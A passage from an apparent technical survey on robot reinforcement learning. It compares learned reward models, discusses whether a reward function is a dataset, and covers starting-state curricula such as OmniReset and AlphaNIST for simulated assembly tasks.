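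The RoboReward, Robometer and RARM projects tested their rewards on real robots that had already learned from demonstrations. These robots' policies turn random noise into movements, and the learning algorithm, DSRL, learns which noise to give them. The table shows success rates before and after practice. "Success signal" means the robot was rewarded only for completing the task. The amount of practice differed between projects, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

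| Task | Before practice | Success signal | RoboReward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey, Lee and colleagues | 5% | 75% | 50% | – | – |
| Open a drawer, Lee and colleagues | 10% | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| One-stage task, Liang and colleagues | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Two-stage task, Liang and colleagues | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |
| Open a drawer, Yang and colleagues | 33% | 77% | – | 67% | 97% |
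| Pick up an eraser, Yang and colleagues | 17% | 67% | – | 67% | 83% |
| Pass an object between hands, Yang and colleagues | 7% | 47% | – | 17% | 77% |
| Fold clothes, Yang and colleagues | 7% | 23% | – | 30% | 83% |

Each new reward model did better than the older ones in the paper that introduced it. RoboReward did worse than Robometer in Robometer's tests, and Robometer did worse than RARM in RARM's. Developers choose the tasks and know their own method best, so RARM's lead may also shrink when other people test it.

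A learned reward can also work less well than a simple success signal. In both of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a person's yes-or-no verdict at the end of each attempt trained better policies than RoboReward's five-point score. Robots trained with Robometer to pass an object between hands did much worse than robots trained with only a success signal. In all of these tasks, the robot already succeeded some of the time before practising, which makes a success signal far more useful than it would be to an untrained network. When folding clothes, however, the robot almost never completed a fold by chance, and both dense rewards beat the success signal.

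### Where the scores go wrong

The most harmful mistakes are high scores for failures, because the robot learns to repeat those failures. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. The program then ended the attempt and counted it as a success.

Yang and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, rewarding each new high in the estimated progress. With Robometer's estimates, the failed attempt earned 88% as much as the successful one. With RARM's it earned 50%, but when RARM's test for a good match was removed, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much as the successful one. This is only one pair of attempts, but it suggests that folding is hard to score because a bad fold can look a lot like a good one. Yang and colleagues expect similar trouble with small contact changes and grasp stability,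 both of which peg insertion depends on, because ordinary colour images may not show them.

The wording of an instruction can also change the reward. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave reward models the same video with about nine versions of its instruction, all with the same meaning. In one case, a model's score changed from 1 to 5 when "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" became "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, GPT-5.1 gave the same video both a failing and a passing score in 30% of cases, and the two RoboReward models did so in 9% and 11%. The RoboReward models had an advantage because they were trained on a separate part of the collection that the test videos come from.

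A robot practising a single task normally gets the same instruction every time, so its rewards would not contradict each other. But whoever writes the instruction also chooses a reward by choosing the wording, usually without knowing it. Finding a wording that works could become another form of reward tuning.

Models also do worse on robots and viewpoints that are rare in their training data. RoboReward's average error was 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot, about twice its overall error. ReWiND gave a low score to a successful demonstration of washing a plate. Zhang and colleagues blame the camera angle, a partly hidden sponge, and the lack of two-armed robots in the public data.

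### What people still have to do

None of these methods requires code that measures progress on a new task. They replace it with different kinds of human work:

| Method | Work for each new task | Work done once and reused |
|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues | About 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers | None |
| Reward sketching, Cabi and colleagues | Demonstrations, and sketches of 585 to 1,201 episodes | Over 400 hours of recordings |
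| ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues | An instruction and a success signal during practice | About five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus public recordings |
| RoboReward, Lee and colleagues | An instruction | 45,072 scored examples, most with automatic labels |
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | An instruction | Over a million recordings |
| RARM, Yang and colleagues | One demonstration | Ordinary videos |

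The human work needed for each new task has fallen from hundreds of sketches to one sentence or one demonstration, at least for tasks that resemble the training data. But the data shared across tasks has grown enormously, and much of it comes from people steering robots through tasks. Whether this counts as removing human-engineered structure depends partly on whether a reward is a kind of dataset.

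Some of these methods still need a separate way to detect success. In ReWiND's real-robot tests, a person signals success, which earns the robot a bonus and ends the attempt. Zhang and colleagues considered using a cutoff on the model's score instead, but the scores for a finished task vary too much between new tasks. RARM's simulated experiments use both the learned reward and the simulator's success signal.

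Robometer comes closest to doing without one. In its real-robot practice tests, its success output ended each attempt and moved the robot on to the next stage, and people only had to put the objects back. This output seems good enough for simple pick-and-place tasks but is less reliable elsewhere. Liang and colleagues tested how well Robometer detects failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks. On a score that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.81 but got only 0.58 for folding a towel.

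Success may be harder to learn to judge than progress. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model to classify whether the task had succeeded and others to score progress. Policies trained with the progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained with the simulator's true success signal, while those trained with the learned success classifier did significantly worse.

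## In what sense is a reward function a dataset?

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer's reward model on over a million recordings, whereas AlphaNIST rewards assembly mainly by testing whether a part is within a millimetre of its place. Calling a reward function a dataset fits Robometer much better, but it can mean several things. It might mean that the reward summarizes labelled examples, defines which behaviour the robot should copy, or does the job that training data does in other kinds of machine learning. If any of these is also true of a hand-written success test, learning from "only" a success signal may involve more human input than it seems to.

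### Rewards made from examples

For learned rewards, the comparison is almost literal. The classifier in VICE-RAQ, for example, turns about 80 success images and the robot's own recordings into a function that scores new images. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, go further and train a policy from success examples without a separate reward function. They call this example-based control. Their method, recursive classification, trains a network C(s, a) to predict whether taking action a in situation s will lead to success later:

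1. A person supplies examples of the finished task, such as an open drawer. They don't need to show how to open it.
2. The robot practises and stores each situation, the action it took and the situation that followed.
3. The network learns to output 1 for the success examples.
4. For a stored step, the label comes from the network's own prediction C′ for the next situation. The algorithm converts C′ into a ratio, w = C′/(1 − C′), and uses γw/(1 + γw) as the label, where γ is the discount factor.
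5. The policy shifts towards actions for which C is higher, and the robot goes back to practising.

If w is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the label is 0.495/1.495, or about 0.33, which converts back to a ratio of 0.495. The ratio for the earlier situation is therefore the later ratio multiplied by γ. Over many updates, high predictions spread backwards from the success examples to the actions that lead to them, much as value does in Q-learning.

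With 200 success examples per task, the method did better than earlier ones on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which the other methods made no progress. With camera images, it learned two reaching tasks and made progress on clearing an object off a table, but struggled with the harder tasks. It also failed when the examples were complete expert demonstrations, presumably because every moment of a demonstration then counts as a success.

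The mathematics still contains a reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when there are few enough states to list, their method's updates match those of a standard algorithm whose reward is proportional to the probability that the current state solves the task. Nobody has to calculate that probability, but the success examples alone don't determine it, because it also depends on how often the person encountered each state, whether or not that state solved the task.

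In one of their illustrations, a person tidying a room usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near a shelf on the floor. High shelves are then common among the success examples and rare in the robot's recordings. If the algorithm assumes that the person and the robot encounter situations equally often, it rates high shelves as the better place. So even here, the reward comes from two datasets and an assumption about how they relate.

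A hand-written reward doesn't summarize examples. Nobody fitted AlphaNIST's one-millimetre test to labelled pictures of assembled parts. But such a reward can be used to make a dataset. Krack and colleagues made their training data by using hand-written rewards to label scenes from a simulator.

### Rewards as a target for behaviour

In imitation learning, the recordings define a target, which is to act the way the person in them acted. A reward can define a target too. Let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, and let p(τ) be its probability under some initial policy. The target distribution is

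p*(τ) = p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) / Z

where R(τ) is the attempt's total reward, α is a positive number that sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Attempts with a high reward become more common than they were under the initial policy, and the rest become rarer.

Suppose the initial policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With α = 1, successes make up 23% of the target distribution. With α = 0.2, they make up 94%. As α approaches zero, only successes remain, in the same proportions as the initial policy produced them. The target is then what someone would get by recording the robot under the initial policy for a very long time and deleting every failure.

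Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a common way of training language models aims at this kind of target. The training rewards good text and penalizes the model, with strength α, for moving away from its original behaviour. They also point out that ordinary supervised training can be described as matching the distribution of the training set.

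Supervised training measures the mismatch on examples from the dataset, while reinforcement learning measures it on the policy's own output, so a good behaviour that the policy never produces has no effect on training. Without the penalty, nothing in the reinforcement learning objective preserves the variety of the original behaviour either. Korbak and colleagues consider this loss of variety a serious fault in a language model, but it may be acceptable in a robot that reliably inserts a peg the same way every time.

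Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives a target of this form for controlling a system and warns that it can favour very risky actions when the outcome is partly random. For example, a robot may sometimes succeed because it dropped the peg and the peg happened to bounce into the hole, which the robot can't reproduce by copying the drop. To avoid this problem, Levine holds the physics fixed and lets only the robot's choice of actions change.

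### Copying one's own successes

With a 0/1 reward, ordinary policy-gradient learning turns out to be a form of imitation. Without discounting, the average return J is simply the probability of success, which is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible attempts. Here p(τ) is the probability of the attempt under the current policy. The gradient ∇J, the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise J fastest, is

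∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

The second step uses a rule from calculus, ∇log p = ∇p / p. Failures have R(τ) = 0 and drop out, which leaves the sum of p(τ) ∇log p(τ) over the successes. Dividing p(τ) by P(success) gives the probability of an attempt given that it succeeded, so

∇J = P(success) · E[∇log p(τ) | success]

where E[… | success] is the average over successful attempts. The probability p(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of what the physics does in response. The physics doesn't depend on the network's weights, so ∇log p(τ) is just the sum of ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) over the steps of the attempt. Imitation learning uses the same expression to make a network more likely to repeat a recorded action. The robot therefore learns as if its own successes were demonstrations.

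The factor P(success) makes the updates tiny when successes are rare. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) removes this factor by averaging over only the successful attempts, which follows the gradient of log P(success). When training covers many problems, this gives more weight to the ones the learner rarely solves, but it still doesn't help with a problem the learner has never solved.

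Algorithms with a critic also learn from failures, because they make the actions in a failed attempt less probable. On average, this does not change the direction of the update.

Suppose a robot has two ways to insert a peg. Tilting it first works 60% of the time, and pushing it straight down works 10% of the time. At first, the policy tilts the peg in 20% of attempts and pushes straight down in the rest, so it succeeds in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of attempts. Tilting accounts for 12 of those 20 percentage points, or 60% of the successes.

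If a single weight θ sets the probability of tilting to 1/(1 + e^−θ), then ∇log π is 0.8 for tilting and −0.2 for pushing straight. Its average over the successes is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Multiplying by the success rate of 0.2 gives a gradient of 0.08. Differentiating the success rate directly gives the same number.

A policy-gradient algorithm takes a small step in this direction and then collects new attempts. A bolder learner could copy its successes completely before trying again:

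| Policy | Attempts that tilt the peg | Success rate | Successes that tilt the peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After copying once | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| After copying twice | 90% | 55% | 98% |
| After copying three times | 98% | 59% | 99.7% |

Copying works quickly here because the choice of action makes a big difference. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example where the choice makes almost no difference. One action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. Copying the successes once raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible improvement. Russo proves that exact copying never makes a policy worse, and that the improvement depends on how much the success rate varies between the actions the policy takes.

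Suppose that moving the peg in a small spiral would work 95% of the time, but the initial policy never does this. The success test would give a spiral insertion a reward of 1, but no spiral would appear among the successes. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that for problems with a finite number of states and actions, repeatedly copying successes approaches the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy takes with some probability. A robot's policy usually gives every movement some small probability, so in practice the spiral would be extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

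In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) similarly conclude that language models make no progress this way if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### Better data, then a better policy

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, extend this account to other rewards and other algorithms. They treat the data as something to optimize alongside the policy. If q(τ) is any distribution over attempts and π(τ) is the probability of an attempt under the current policy, then for rewards that are never negative

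log J ≥ E_q[log R(τ)] − D(q, π)

Here E_q is the average over attempts drawn from q, and D(q, π) measures how far q is from the policy's behaviour. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average return, and a learner can raise this bound by alternating between two steps.

In the data step, the policy stays fixed and the algorithm chooses a distribution q over attempts that earn a high reward while staying close to the policy's own behavior. With a 0/1 reward, the best q is the distribution of the policy's own successful attempts. In the policy step, the data stay fixed and the network learns to imitate them through ordinary supervised learning.

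Several methods fit this description, and they differ mainly in how they improve the data. The simplest collects attempts with a noisy version of the policy and keeps the best 10%. Guided policy search optimizes individual trajectories, and hindsight experience replay changes the goal.

This description of reinforcement learning makes the policy step look easy and leaves most of the difficulty in the data step. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta list how to explore for better data as an open question, and they warn that repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

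The robot also has to keep collecting new attempts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that imitating a fixed set of successes from an earlier policy raises only a lower bound on the success rate. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training only on positive examples keeps a policy close to the one that produced them, and this limits its progress until it generates new ones. Both papers are about language models, but a robot that kept training only on its first hundred clumsy insertions would have the same problem.

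At any moment in training with a 0/1 reward, the robot is learning to imitate a definite set of examples, so the comparison with a dataset is exact in that respect. But training produces this set, whereas the dataset in ordinary supervised learning exists before training starts. The reward function is also only one of the things that determine the set's contents.

### Who decides what the robot learns

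A reward function can also be compared to a dataset because people use both to choose what a system learns. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that a car detector and an airplane detector may use the same training objective, so the choice of data determines what each one detects. The choice of reward has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A robot with the same arm, camera and algorithm can learn to lift a peg or to insert it, depending on what is rewarded.

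*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) argues that the reward in every environment Mathewson knows of comes from people who decided what counts as good. This includes rewards that seem neutral. The programs that mastered Go received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Go rule sets give different results in rare cases, so the researchers had to choose a rule set that a computer could use to score games.

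Editing a reward can closely resemble editing a dataset, as in Mathewson's account of a racing program from Sony AI. The program earned rewards for progress around the track, and it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough rather than risk a collision by passing. The designers noticed this and added a reward for overtaking, much as a team whose image classifier kept missing red cars would probably add pictures of red cars to its training data.

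People also make such decisions outside the reward function. In Park and colleagues' removal tests on AllegroHand, the starting states mattered as much as the dense reward. A supervised dataset contains both the situations and the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning, different parts of the design determine which situations the learner encounters and how they are scored.

Mathewson also asks whether a robot would still need reinforcement learning if people had collected enough data to learn good rewards, since it could perhaps imitate the data directly. Mathewson answers that a robot may learn from imitation what to do in similar situations, while the underlying reward might capture something more fundamental. The difference would matter for the spiral insertion, because a success test can detect that a method works even if it appears in none of the recordings, provided the robot tries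 it.

### What a reward doesn't contain

A reward function differs from a dataset mainly in that it contains no situations. The test for an inserted peg can label any scene, but in robot learning the scenes come from the starting states, the policy and the physics together. Two robots with the same reward can therefore learn from very different data if one always starts with the peg on the table and the other sometimes starts with it half inserted.

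A label in supervised learning normally gives the right answer, but a reward doesn't, and a single reward can be misleading without the ones that follow it. With potential-based shaping, for example, a robot gets a bonus for moving the peg next to the hole, although stopping there would be a failure.

Potential-based shaping also shows that very different reward functions can have the same best policy. Two different collections of photographs can likewise train equally good car detectors, so this is a weaker objection to treating a reward function as a dataset than it may seem. The choice of reward function or photographs can still affect how quickly the system learns.

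Some tasks can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes those policies better than all others. No such reward exists for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the current position. The four acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down.

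A robot that sorts blocks can have the same difficulty. Suppose it has to put a red block and a blue block into different trays, and it doesn't matter which colour goes where. If the state records only the colour of the block in the gripper, the reward can depend only on a colour and a tray:

| Sort | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | Yes | r(red, left) + r(blue, right) |
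| Red right, blue left | Yes | r(red, right) + r(blue, left) |
| Both left | No | r(red, left) + r(blue, left) |
| Both right | No | r(red, right) + r(blue, right) |

The two acceptable sorts together contain the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have equal totals, and the acceptable sorts can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A reward can make certain actions best in each state, but then every policy that combines those actions is also best.

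A dataset could easily contain recordings of both acceptable sorts and neither of the unacceptable ones. But a policy trained on all of them, with no memory of where it put the first block, might still mix the two acceptable sorts. The simple solution in both cases is to include the contents of the trays in the state. A designer could also require red on the left and blue on the right, which an ordinary reward can express.

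Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. I doubt this matters much for robot manipulation, because most success tests concern the final arrangement of objects, as in peg insertion. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This may matter more, because a person who writes a reward may need to know where the robot will use it.

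### A labelling rule

The claim that a reward function is a dataset is literally true of learned rewards but not of hand-written ones. As a claim about the target of learning, it holds only if the "dataset" is what the reward, the policy, the physics and the starting states produce together. The reward also does some of what a dataset does in other kinds of machine learning, but so do other parts of the design.

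A hand-written reward is better described as a labelling rule than as a dataset. Researchers also use rewards to label existing recordings. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024), for instance, converts people's preferences into reward labels for a dataset, so that a standard algorithm can train on it.

"Filter" describes a 0/1 reward well when the robot copies its successes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a direct version, in which the designer keeps only the demonstrations with high rewards and trains a policy to imitate them. The word suits dense rewards less well because they grade many moments within an attempt instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole.

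Calling a reward function a dataset can make a system appear to have more human input than it does. A one-line success test can label a million simulated attempts, but a person wrote only the one line. Most of what the robot learns from those labels, such as which grips slip and which angles jam, comes from the simulator's physics. A dense or learned reward usually contains more human knowledge than a one-line test.

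## Can varied starting states replace a shaped reward?

A one-line success test contains little human knowledge, but an untrained robot that starts with the peg on the table almost never passes it. A designer can start some attempts closer to success instead of adding hints to the reward.

In the earlier example, an untrained policy that managed each of four stages once in 20 tries needed about 160,000 attempts for one insertion. If attempts start with the peg held over the hole, only the push remains, and the first success takes about 20 attempts. Once the robot has mastered the push, attempts can start with the peg gripped on the table. If the robot then lifts the peg by chance, it can finish the insertion. At about 20 attempts per stage, the first successes at all four stages take about 80 attempts, plus the practice needed to master each stage.

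An algorithm with a critic does much of this without a planned order. Suppose the critic has learned to predict a return of 0.9 whenever the gripper holds the peg over the hole. If an attempt that starts with the peg on the table reaches this position, the predicted return rises from near 0 to 0.9, and the algorithm can make the actions that led there more probable even if the robot then drops the peg. High predicted returns spread backwards from the hole to the grasp, then to the table.

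### Working backwards from the goal

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to a method called "learning from easy missions", in which the starting states begin close to the goal and move away over a series of tasks. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, made the process automatic:

1. A person supplies one state in which the task is complete, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg.
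2. The program puts the simulator in that state and moves the robot at random for 50 steps. Each situation along the way becomes a possible starting state.
3. The robot trains from 200 of these states and 100 from earlier rounds, which keeps it from forgetting what it has learned.
4. The program keeps the starts from which the robot succeeded in 10% to 90% of attempts.
5. Random movements from those starts produce the next batch, some of it farther from the goal.

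Step 2 uses random movements because randomly chosen positions would often be physically impossible. A small change in the joint angles can put the robot's hand inside the peg, whereas any position the robot reaches by moving is valid.

In simulation, an arm with seven joints had to slide a ring down a tightly fitting peg and work a key into a lock, with a reward only for finishing. Without the curriculum, it succeeded in about 10% of attempts with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts where the task was nearly finished. With the curriculum, it also succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. The arm trained without the curriculum had easy starts too, since the ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the test's starting states. It learned to finish only from those starts, so a few easy starts were not enough with this algorithm and this amount of practice.

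Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference with the ring but considerably worsened results with the key, which has to turn, move forward and turn back. The robot didn't need the penalty's guidance near the goal, and farther away that guidance got it stuck.

Like potential-based shaping, changing the distribution of starting states doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as the new distribution covers the same states. The distribution still matters in practice, because a network may do better from some starting states at the expense of others.

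The method assumes that a program can put the scene into any state, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible on a real table. It also assumes that random movements can lead from the goal to the ordinary starting states and back, which rules out tasks with an irreversible step, such as gluing two parts together. Even a reversible step may be unlikely to happen by chance. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) makes this objection and takes its starting states from demonstrations instead, working backwards from the end of each recording.

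### OmniReset

Yin and colleagues build the intermediate states directly, without demonstrations or a gradual expansion from the goal. Their method, OmniReset, appeared in March 2026. It asks the user for three things: the object to move, the positions that count as the goal, and the region in which the robot may work. From these, a program produces four families of starting states:

| Family | Where the object starts | Where the gripper starts |
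|---|---|---|
| Reaching | In any position on the table | Anywhere in the workspace |
| Near the object | In any position on the table | Close to a possible grasp, open or closed |
| Stable grasp | In the air | Holding the object |
| Near the goal | At the goal or slightly dislodged from it | Close to a possible grasp |

The possible grasps come from a grasp sampler, which uses the object's shape to calculate 1,000 ways to grip it. For the last family, the program places the object at the goal and applies small random forces to dislodge it, so a peg, for example, can end up at many different depths in its hole. The program then runs the simulator for a few steps, throws out impossible scenes and stores the rest. During training, every stored scene is equally likely to start an attempt.

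The reward has five terms, with the same weights for every task:

- 1 when the object's position and orientation are close enough to the goal
- up to 0.1 for having the gripper near the object, calculated as 0.1 × (1 − tanh(d/σ)), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the reward fades
- up to 0.1 for having the object near the goal, half of it for position and half for orientation
- small penalties for large, abrupt or fast movements
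- a penalty of 100 for an abnormal state of the robot

OmniReset still uses a dense reward that includes proximity, though without tuning it for each task. The paper reports that moderate changes to the reward weights made little difference and that the variety of starting states mattered most. Its ablation tests varied the number of simulated scenes and the range of grasps, so they don't show whether the robot could have learned without the two proximity terms.

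The trained policies succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing on a table leg and 90% at fitting a drawer. Three comparison methods, each given 100 successful demonstrations, made some progress when the object started within a two-centimetre square, but did poorly when it could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 30 centimetres.

OmniReset's robot learned the task backwards, although nobody had put the starting states in order. It first succeeded from starts near the goal, then from starts with the object already held, and finally from starts with the object lying on the table. With fewer simulated scenes running in parallel, it made progress near the goal but did not learn the whole task. Yin and colleagues think large batches help because, early in training, most starts fail, and a small batch might contain too few successes to preserve what the robot has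 learned.

The drawer policy stopped using stable grasps and learned to flip the drawer over and push it in. The table-leg policy pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip. The policies therefore did not simply pass through the four families in turn. The starting states made grasping easy to discover but did not require the robot to use it.

### Practising what is half learned

Choosing starting states evenly wastes practice on situations that the robot has mastered or can't yet handle. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes success-guided sampling, which estimates the success rate from each starting state using its last 100 outcomes and favours states with middling rates. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization also adjusted difficulty to performance, but it changed physical properties such as friction instead of the starting state.

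AlphaNIST, the assembly system by Zhang and colleagues, uses a simple version of the rule. The probability q of choosing a start is

q ∝ ε + √(p(1 − p))

where ε is a small positive number that keeps every start in use. The square root is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.1 at 1%. Apart from ε, a start that the robot solves half the time therefore gets five times as much practice as one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

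This formula suits a 0/1 reward because it measures how far outcomes typically differ from the critic's predictions. If the critic correctly predicts a return of p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and a failure falls short of it by p, so the root-mean-square difference is √(p(1 − p)). The robot therefore practises most where outcomes differ most from the predictions, and those differences drive the update.

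Every estimate is zero at first, so AlphaNIST begins by choosing starting states evenly. The first successes come from nearly finished assemblies, which the robot then practices more. As it masters them, AlphaNIST chooses them less often and harder starts more often. The robot's results determine the order, so nobody has to decide how difficult each start is.

How much the weighting helps depends on the task and on the computing power available. *A Balanced Data Diet* compares it with even sampling on two simulated assembly tasks:

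| Task | Scenes in parallel | Even sampling | Success-guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a rod in a hole | 32,000 | 0% | Learned the task |
| Putting a rod in a hole | 256,000 | About 98% | About 98% |
| Screwing a nut onto a bolt | About 1 million | 6% | 70% |

Success-guided sampling reduced the number of scenes needed for the rod, and it was unnecessary with enough scenes. A million scenes were not enough for the nut without it.

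The same work tested which starting states the rod task needed. Without nearly finished starts, success was 0% from both held and loose rods in all three training runs. Without held rods, one of the three runs collapsed, and average success from loose rods fell from 96% to 64%. Better sampling can't make up for a missing stage, because a start that always fails gives the program no basis for choosing it over others. *A Balanced Data Diet* describes choosing which starts to make available as still an open problem.

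### AlphaNIST

AlphaNIST, published in October 2026, removes the proximity terms that OmniReset kept. Its tasks come from a standard test of robotic assembly, Assembly Task Board #1 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The board has 20 parts to assemble, including pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, and the smallest are four millimetres across. The policy controls a simulated arm with a two-finger gripper.

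The reward is the one described earlier: 1 for bringing the part within a millimetre of its final position, which ends the attempt, minus a control cost at every step:

c(‖a‖² + ‖q̇‖² + ‖τ‖²)

Here, a is the action, q̇ contains the joint speeds, τ contains the torques, and c is the same for all tasks. The attempt also ends when time runs out or a joint exceeds its speed or torque limit.

Each entry in the bank of starting states specifies a part and a complete scene. The scenes range from loose parts to partly finished assemblies. One policy trains on all 20 tasks and recognizes the part from its shape, without a task label.

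Zhang and colleagues also trained 20 separate policies, one for each part, with the same amount of practice for each policy as the shared one received in total. They repeated both experiments with two dense terms added to the reward, one for having the gripper near the part and one for aligning the part with its final orientation. With 64,000 scenes in parallel, the success rates at the end of training were:

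| Reward | One policy for all 20 tasks | Average of 20 separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Success and control cost | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| The same with dense terms | 17.8% | 78.3% |

These figures cover all the starting states, including the partly assembled ones, so 98.2% is not the success rate for parts that start loose on the board. The shared policy took 410 GPU-hours to train, compared with about 16,100 for the 20 separate policies.

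Sharing one policy across tasks helped most with small parts. Without dense reward terms, the policies trained separately on the four-millimetre nut, peg and rod almost never succeeded from random starts, because such small parts were hard to pick up. The shared policy learned all three, so practice on other tasks partly made up for the missing dense reward terms, presumably because the policy could reuse what it had learned from grasping larger parts.

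Dense reward terms may have helped on these small parts when each part had its own policy. The lowest score among the separate policies with dense terms was 45%, for the four-millimetre nut. The near-zero scores without dense terms are for random starts only, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that varied starts did not fully replace a shaped reward when a robot practised a single difficult part.

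A second experiment compared ways of choosing the starts. With 256,000 scenes in parallel, the shared policy achieved these success rates on a fixed set of test starts:

| Reward | Even sampling | Success-guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Success and control cost | 84.3% | 97.4% |
| The same with dense terms | 34.3% | 77.4% |

Training with even sampling already reached 84.3% without dense terms, so most of that success came from having the starts and enough practice. The dense reward failed at 64,000 scenes, but the table also shows that with four times as many scenes, the shared policy with dense terms reached 77.4%, though it remained well behind.

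Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to assemble several parts in one attempt, with 15 seconds per part and no reward until every part was in place. The policies succeeded in 99% of attempts with one part, 92% with five and 84% with ten. If success on each part were independent, 84% with ten parts would mean about 98.3% per part. The robot chose the order itself. In one attempt, it moved a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, and then came back for the connector.

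Like QT-Opt's policy, the policies developed techniques that no reward term described. The robot put down a peg it had gripped in the middle and picked it up again near one end, leaving enough of it free to insert. It also turned a small nut along its thread by repeatedly tapping one side.

AlphaNIST has been tested only in simulation, and its policy receives point clouds instead of camera images. The simulated arm stays within the speed and torque limits of the real one, but Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the policy will work despite sensor errors, delays or inaccurate contact physics. *A Balanced Data Diet* reports a large drop in success rate between simulation and a real arm. Its nut-and-bolt policy succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts, while a camera-based copy of that policy succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts on the real arm.

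### Why did the dense reward fail?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms favour different partial solutions for different shapes, while the success reward gives all 20 tasks the same objective. Being close to a gear may require different behaviour from being close to a nut, and a single network has to learn both. This explanation fits the finding that the same terms did far less harm when each part had its own policy.

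Another possible explanation is loitering, as in the earlier example where a bonus for being beside the hole made hovering pay more than inserting the peg. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, but their settings allow a rough calculation, which is not from their paper. Each dense term has a weight of 0.01, and a full attempt has 375 steps. Suppose each term can reach 1 before weighting, as OmniReset's proximity terms do. A robot that holds the part close and perfectly aligned then earns 0.02 per step:

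| Behaviour | Reward without discounting | Reward with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1 |
| Hover for 50 steps (2 seconds) | 1 | 0.79 |
| Hover for a full attempt (15 seconds) | 7.5 | 1.95 |

Hovering can therefore yield more reward than finishing, even with a discount and an imperfect position. Without discounting, the robot could match the success reward by collecting 13% of the maximum dense reward throughout the attempt. With γ = 0.99, it would need about half.

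The calculation shows that loitering could be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that any policy loitered. The paper doesn't give the discount factor or the range of the dense terms. The control cost would also reduce the reward for hovering, though only slightly if the robot holds still. More importantly, the separate policies had the same incentive to loiter and still succeeded 78.3% of the time, so loitering alone can't explain why the shared policy did so much worse. It might have contributed if hovering near a part is easy to learn for all 20 tasks at once, while finishing requires a different skill for each.

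Videos of the failed attempts could help settle this by showing whether the robot waits beside the hole or never reaches it. A better test would be to turn the dense reward terms into a potential, which would remove the incentive to wait, so any remaining failures would need another explanation.

AlphaNIST's comparison is therefore weaker evidence about dense rewards in general than the gap between 98.2% and 17.8% suggests. Its dense terms had fixed weights and were of a kind already known to reward hovering. OmniReset used similar terms successfully. Zhang and colleagues say their weights of 0.01 match OmniReset's, but OmniReset's printed weights are 0.1. OmniReset's formula also gives another 1 for every step that meets the success test, so if the attempt continues after success, finishing early always earns more reward than waiting. AlphaNIST does show that a robot can learn these tasks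 without any reward for progress.

### Replacing the reward with a curriculum

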